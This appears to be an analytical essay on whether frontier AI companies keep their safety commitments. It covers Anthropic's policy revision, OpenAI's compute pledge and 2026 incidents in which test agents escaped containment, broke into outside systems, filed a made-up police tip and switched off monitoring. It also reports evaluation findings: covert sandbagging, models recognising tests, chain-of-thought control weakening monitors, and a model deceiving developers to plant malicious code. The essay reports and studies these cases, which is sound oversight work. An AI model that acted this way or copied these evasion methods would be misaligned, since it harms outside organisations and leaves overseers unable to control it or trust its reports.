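Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, meaning that the company would have to keep its commitments even if it was later tempted to break them. Habryka had been asking them about Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier. He recalls that they disputed that promise but told him in almost every conversation that the RSP was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company.

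This is one person's memory of private conversations, but Karnofsky largely accepts the point. He has written that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and that he wishes the original policy had not encouraged it.

They disagree about how much harm it did. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the commitment, and another critic says that some made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for specifics, but people who took a job at Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, because of a private assurance may not want to say so publicly.

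Karnofsky's main defence is that he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of policies like the RSP. He helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and his aims were much the same as those Anthropic later listed for the RSP. METR's proposal suggested that companies might include an escape clause in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to tell its employees, board and the authorities openly that its work was no longer safe.

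Habryka finds Karnofsky's statements to him clear and consistent, but objects that Anthropic's staff did not describe the RSP that way. The 2023 text supports Habryka. METR had suggested an exception for competition, but Anthropic left it out of its first version and made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anyone who read that version carefully would have become more confident that Anthropic would pause alone.

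Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replies that he always presented the RSP as a step towards regulation. He says the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that the company has now changed it because the plan to turn such policies into law is very unlikely to succeed. His reply explains why Anthropic changed the policy, but does less to answer the complaint that it broke a promise. A company can hope for a law and still promise to act before it passes, as Anthropic appeared to do in 2023.

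One critic also questioned how badly the plan for regulation had failed. Karnofsky had written that no law came close to requiring companies to pause under certain conditions. But developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is linked to its AI Act, agree to proceed only if they have judged the most serious risks acceptable. That is close to the principle Anthropic removed from the RSP, although the companies do much of the judging themselves.

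### A separate framework for the law

California's SB 53 and similar laws require Anthropic to publish a safety framework. Anthropic complies partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP and, in Nathan Calvin's view, weaker.

The split matters because such laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company puts its modest promises in the legal document and its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, the authorities may be able to enforce only the modest ones. The company can also rewrite the voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February, without changing the legal document.

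Anthropic says the documents have different purposes. It wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It also uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, while California's law sets specific thresholds. A legal framework might therefore cover more dangers than the RSP but commit Anthropic to less on each. This is a good reason to have a second document, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have put the RSP's promises there too.

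### The text, the impression and the decision

By the text alone, Anthropic did not break its promise, because it withdrew the promise before it required a pause. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the levels for which it might be unable to provide safeguards. It also didn't use the competitor clause, and wrote that the situation in which careful developers stop while others race ahead had "not yet arisen". The policy had always allowed the board to make changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

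Anthropic did, however, tell readers in 2023 that most updates would be "incremental", and it mentioned a "substantial loosening" only in connection with an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 was a substantial loosening without an emergency. Karnofsky says he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change almost beyond recognition, but Anthropic didn't tell the public that. The company stayed within its rules, since an expectation is not a promise, but those rules constrain it very little if it can cancel a promise whenever the promise is about to become difficult to keep.

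Anthropic has less of a defence for the impression it gave. Williams and Freund write that many people appear to have taken the pause for a binding commitment despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression". While the misunderstanding lasted, the company benefited from looking more cautious than its rivals without having to pause.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first and became more positive after studying the details. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in return. They prefer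 the last option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and because no other frontier lab explains its decisions in such a structured way.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Admitting to a high risk in a report and releasing the model anyway will probably draw less attention than breaking a clear promise, which would cause a scandal. They also worry that rivals will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

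Their case for honesty is persuasive if the only alternative was a promise Anthropic would have broken. But they also suggest commitments it could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. None of these would require Anthropic to stop while a rival continued, so the collective action problem can't explain why it left them out.

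## Do the companies do what they say they do?

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, even a clearly worded one, because most of the evidence is inside the company. They have to rely on what the companies publish, a few cases that journalists and watchdogs have documented, and a series of accidents in 2026 that revealed how some safeguards worked in practice.

### The White House commitments

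Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what each company had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met.

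The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The table shows the average score on each commitment and the scores of four companies.

| Commitment | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
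| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
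| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The 92% score for marking AI-made content is inflated. Half the companies earned most of those points automatically because they don't make models that produce images or audio. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Of the eight commitments, the companies did worst at protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary but 23% in their results, either of which would be the lowest. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, is listed with no points in the text but full marks in the table. Some companies scored nothing because they hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment made little sense for them. Others may have good security but prefer not to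 disclose details that could help thieves.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the study covers only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to disclose anything. A high score shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice worked. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

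The commitments were vague, which made them harder to score. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Because companies earned about half of the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting.

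The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies that sell models have a commercial reason to report this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

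### Late and missing safety reports

Public reporting should be the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

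Neither company conceded that it had broken a promise. OpenAI's reply has some support in the 2023 text, which applies the first signatories' commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 should have had a report if "current" means July 2023, but OpenAI was probably entitled to skip it if the word means the day of each release. Google's reply is weaker, since calling a release experimental doesn't make the model less capable.

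### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

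*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said it never received anything close to that share. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. The sources were anonymous, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. But Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

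Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which four people who worked on or closely with the team say it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, less than the company had promised. A researcher on the team said most of that came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

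The pledge was worded so loosely that, under one reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The reported share fits only the last reading, under which OpenAI would still have owed nearly all of the computing power when it disbanded the team.

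The percentages are also shares of different totals. The pledge was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's computing power. If OpenAI's total had tripled in the meantime, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one, still less than a third of the promised amount.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". OpenAI disputed the claim in The New Yorker that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money, but it hasn't publicly conceded or rebutted the main accusation. The accounts of so many people, including a named leader of the team, make it very likely that OpenAI fell far short of what most readers would have taken the promise to mean.

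Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately by keeping researchers who might otherwise have left. It could then delay fulfilling it, and the public had no figures to check its progress.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break California's law?

Nobody could take OpenAI to court merely for breaking a voluntary commitment. California partly changed this with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbidden them to mislead people about whether they comply. The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks of the law taking effect.

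On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to lack these safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against criminals using the model.

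OpenAI replied that its framework requires those extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in testing and that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed.

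OpenAI's defense holds only if it is right about both the wording of its policy and the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin, who had read the documents, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. A company may interpret its own policy, but an interpretation deserves some suspicion when it appears alongside the model release it is used to justify.

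The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets each company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A proven violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the allegation remains unsettled. California sued OpenAI in November, but based its two claims on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

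### Agents on other people's systems

That lawsuit arose from an incident in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal testing of its models' hacking ability. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

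OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed first, and then its monitoring failed too. The complaint notes that, by its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If a court agrees, this will be a clear example of a company failing to do what it said it was doing.

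Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and that OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. This prompted Anthropic to search its past tests for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

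Anthropic had given Claude an exercise in which it had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The exercise was connected to the internet when it should not have been, which Anthropic blamed on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, an outside company that helps test its models. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had broken in until Anthropic told them.

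OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California also says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed private data from Australian government websites in June. The press reported that incident in late September.

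On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour, including exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that a small Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form, but they were incomplete and officials didn't process them. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it restricted some kinds of internet access during training.

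| Incident | What failed | Who found it | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Isolation and monitoring | Hugging Face | Five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| Claude entered three organisations' systems, from April | A test was connected to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | At most nine days after its search began |
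| Claude misused forms and data on outside websites | Limits on internet access | Anthropic, in late September | About two weeks later |

Much less is public about Google and Meta. In November, four civil society groups sued both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company formerly called xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several frontier companies were investigating thousands of possible attacks and losses of control, but its four opening examples all involve agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI says that every major lab has identified the same problem.

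The shortage of detail about Google and Meta doesn't show that their agents behaved better. The companies may have had fewer incidents, searched for them less thoroughly, or published less of what they found. Counting public incidents would therefore be a poor way to rank the companies, because it would reward those that never search their records.

These incidents also show a limitation of the White House study, which could confirm that a company tested its models for dangerous abilities but not that it could do so safely. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 100% on their red-teaming commitment, which includes testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, yet some of the worst incidents happened during such tests.

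### Anthropic's letter to Congress

After disclosing in July that Claude had broken into real organisations, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin listed the letter among his complaints about Anthropic and noted that the company later walked it back. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and took responsibility, but argued that a company shouldn't expect to make no mistakes.

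The letter's explanation was partly right. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a machine and let it believe the network was fictional. A model that follows such an instruction in the wrong place isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic also says Claude did not deliberately try to reach the internet.

The misconfiguration explains how Claude got out, but not everything it did afterwards. According to Straight Arrow News, Anthropic also said that some models stopped when they realised they had broken the rules of the test, while older ones carried on. All of these models had the same kind of access, so the difference must be at least partly due to the models themselves. The older models failed to respect a limit they had recognised, and members of Congress needed to know that when deciding whether better test environments would be enough. This failure doesn't prove that the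 models had hostile goals, since they may have put too much weight on finishing the task.

The false police tip raises the same problem. The model could reach the form because it had internet access, but it made up the sighting.

Anthropic withdrew an account that had made it look better, which few companies like to do. But it had already given that account to the people who would decide how to regulate it, so correcting it early mattered more than usual.

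### Accountability or safeguards that lag behind

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by presenting its disclosures as evidence of accountability. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem common to the industry.

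This point has some merit. Without Anthropic's search, two organisations might never have learned that Claude had been in their systems. Some of California's best evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI also came from the company. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has spoken of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* traces that figure to OpenAI's report to his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

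Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The number of incidents isn't enough to establish that, because the failure rate also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would suggest carelessness, while eighty in ten million might suggest that containment usually works. But even a very low failure rate may be unacceptable if one failure can result in hundreds of agents attacking another company.

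The timing of the disclosures is better evidence. Anthropic reported the July cases within nine days of starting to look, and disclosed the later ones in about two weeks. But the earliest case it reported in July dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. OpenAI learned of an attack by its own agents only when Hugging Face told it. This suggests that the companies disclosed what they knew fairly quickly but were slow to find out what their agents were doing.

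The disclosures also depended on luck. Anthropic examined its old tests only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had also missed the attack, both companies might have gone on testing in the same way for months.

The 80 reported incidents may be an undercount, even if OpenAI has been entirely honest, because a company can disclose only what its monitors record. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

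Some outsiders also doubt the motives behind the disclosures. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". News that a model can break into a well-known company does advertise the model's abilities, so there is good reason to distrust the tone of such announcements. The facts in them can still help victims and regulators.

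Lawsuits built on companies' own reports could discourage other companies from looking carefully for incidents, because a company that never searched would have less evidence to hand over. The civil penalties California seeks are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

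Before the suit, on the day of Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security problems involving their models. Notification helps victims only after someone has found the incident. Anthropic told the White House when it had discovered the October cases, but the government's statement said only that the events had "occurred in the past". Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the company had become faster at noticing such incidents.

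## Would the safety methods be enough if every promise were kept?

Several of the accidents of 2026 began with mistakes that a more careful company could have avoided, such as connecting a test to the internet. Some critics think that nobody has a method for controlling an AI system far more capable than people, so a company could avoid every such mistake, keep all its promises, and still lose control of what it builds.

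### The argument that careful work can't solve the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of this view, which they set out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and Soares is its president.

Their argument starts from how developers train a model, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals. Many different sets of goals could produce the same scores, and developers can't tell from the scores which set the model has. While a model is weak, the difference may never matter. A far more capable system would have options that no model had in training, and might then act on goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky has long compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but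 produced people who use contraception.

The second part of the argument is that developers can retrain a weak system that goes wrong, but a system that could outwit them might prevent this, because being retrained or switched off would get in the way of almost any goal it had. The methods would therefore have to work the first time, on a system unlike any the developers had been able to test.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Mowshowitz calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which good execution and moderate caution are enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he wants Amodei to make a much better safety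 case.

Both sides agree that carelessness makes things worse, but they disagree about whether the problem changes once a system is much more capable than its developers. If each new model closely resembles the last, developers get many chances to correct failures, and Amodei's confidence looks reasonable. But if developers can't correct a failure after some point, their experience before then could mislead them. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, but they can show whether the methods are getting stronger or weaker as models improve.

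This criticism applies beyond Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if they are much harder than that. The harder case is also close to the pessimistic scenario Anthropic described in 2023. The critics are in effect asking why Anthropic now thinks it is in one of the better scenarios.

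### From capability tests to a release

A company's case for releasing a model usually has four parts: tests of whether the model could do serious harm, tests of whether it tends to misbehave, monitoring to catch what the tests missed, and a written explanation of why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, is an unusually detailed example.

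The weakest inference in capability testing is that a model can't do something because it didn't do it in the test. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might reveal more capability. Scoring also involves judgement. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. As a precaution, OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%.

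OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. It decided Astra was not Critical because the model stayed below the threshold on all four tests of biological design. Three of those tests were new, so there is little experience of how well they predict the real danger.

The inference fails if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The lack of a warning from a monitor is therefore now poor evidence that a model is trying its best. Astra did this only under instruction,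 and OpenAI doesn't claim to have seen it sandbag unprompted.

### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

OpenAI's tests of behaviour showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
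| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These results support Amodei's view that developers' choices matter. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. OpenAI designed the third after the Hugging Face attack and says it didn't train Astra on imitations of that test.

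Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour everywhere else. OpenAI acknowledges that an attack rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. The coding simulation covered a wider range of situations, using 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and Astra still received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one flagged case, Astra had been asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

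Some of the fall in flags in the last row of the table could come from worse detection. OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the model's written reasoning, and it also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Worse detection can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI scored tests such as the hacking one by what the model did.

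### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had guessed it was being tested for political flattery and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. The evaluators called that test "somewhat clumsy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in the later Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

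Astra showed awareness of being evaluated more often than its predecessors did. In OpenAI's coding simulation, it did so in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a company initially thinks its model is equally likely to be reliable or bad. A bad model would misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in one it recognises as a test. The company then runs 300 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If a bad model would recognise none of the tests, the chance that the model is bad falls to 5%. If it would recognise half of them, the chance is 18%, and if it would recognise nine in ten, 43%. If it would recognise all of them, the chance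 stays at 50%.

The measured rates can't simply be put into this calculation, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI tried to deal with this by leaving out the simulated tasks in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is useful evidence, but the filter could remove only the suspicions that the models put into words.

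Anthropic accepts that safety evaluations can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that the company warned investors that models might notice they are being tested and behave differently, which would make it hard to tell whether they are safe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's researchers as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

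### Reading the model's reasoning

Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss. Current models write out a chain of thought, which is working text produced before and between their actions, and a second AI system can check it for signs of trouble. The weakest inference in this part is that nothing went wrong because the monitor flagged nothing. Critics of present methods have good reason to pay attention to Astra, because monitoring became less reliable in a single generation of models.

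Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In medium-length chains of thought, GPT-5.5 followed the rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

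In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote far less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. Some of those attacks came with no written reasoning.

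Monitors that also see a model's actions did much better, catching every attack in that experiment. A specialised version caught nearly all the sabotage that OpenAI asked Astra to attempt in copies of the company's own systems. OpenAI's production monitor was less reliable and sometimes didn't give sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team. Actions also reveal little about sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look just like an accidental one.

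When OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while doing other work, a monitor with full access always noticed. This is reassuring because it suggests that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk of undetected misbehaviour is mostly confined to what it can do without writing out its reasoning. But the range of such things is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

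OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers alignment, rather than monitoring, the main protection. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever". But the evidence that Astra is well aligned depends partly on monitoring. That evidence comes largely from behaviour tests, and OpenAI checks whether the results are genuine partly by reading the model's reasoning, which has become less informative.

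OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward the model for what appeared there. It says it won't accept further losses beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but doesn't state the limit. It is also working on replacements, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. OpenAI set out to preserve the readability of its models' reasoning and lost much of it without fully understanding why. That is some evidence against the view that careful execution is enough, though one bad generation doesn't prove that monitoring will fail on more capable systems.

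### What outsiders could conclude about Astra

Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, two of them with access to its chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm bad data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

Zero cases in 20,000 runs means that the true rate is probably below 0.015%, since a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of showing none. That could still mean up to 150 cases in a million runs. The estimate also applies only to situations like the test. Apollo said the low numbers gave no substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned or misaligned, because the testing period was short and the model often recognized that it was being tested.

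In a different kind of test, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects that had nothing to do with the exercise. It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made honest contributions first so that they would trust it and accept malicious code. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it.

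Test recognition also makes this result hard to interpret, but here it may make the model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had acted out of bounds after wrongly saying that parts of their environment were simulated. AISI was still running experiments to find out which explanation fits Astra.

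AISI also looked for cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and found none. It concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it actually does so. AISI also ran out of time to study the model during long tasks. So before the release, outside testers had established that Astra could do several worrying things in artificial conditions, but none of them could say that it was safe.

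A company could fix some of this by giving testers several weeks instead of a few days. Amodei's theory works well for that kind of weakness. Extra time would help less with models recognizing that they are being tested, because testers would also need situations that a very capable model can't tell from real ones.

### Anthropic's judgement that the risk is low

The fourth part of the case is the written judgement, which Anthropic makes in its Risk Reports. In the August 2026 report, which covers its models up to 15 July, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the reasons included the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 in deliberately extreme tests. In one, several Claude agents competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid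 some of its own bad behaviour from evaluation.

METR, the non-profit that helped develop if-then commitments, reviewed this part of the report in October. Mowshowitz says the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and say they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in the process.

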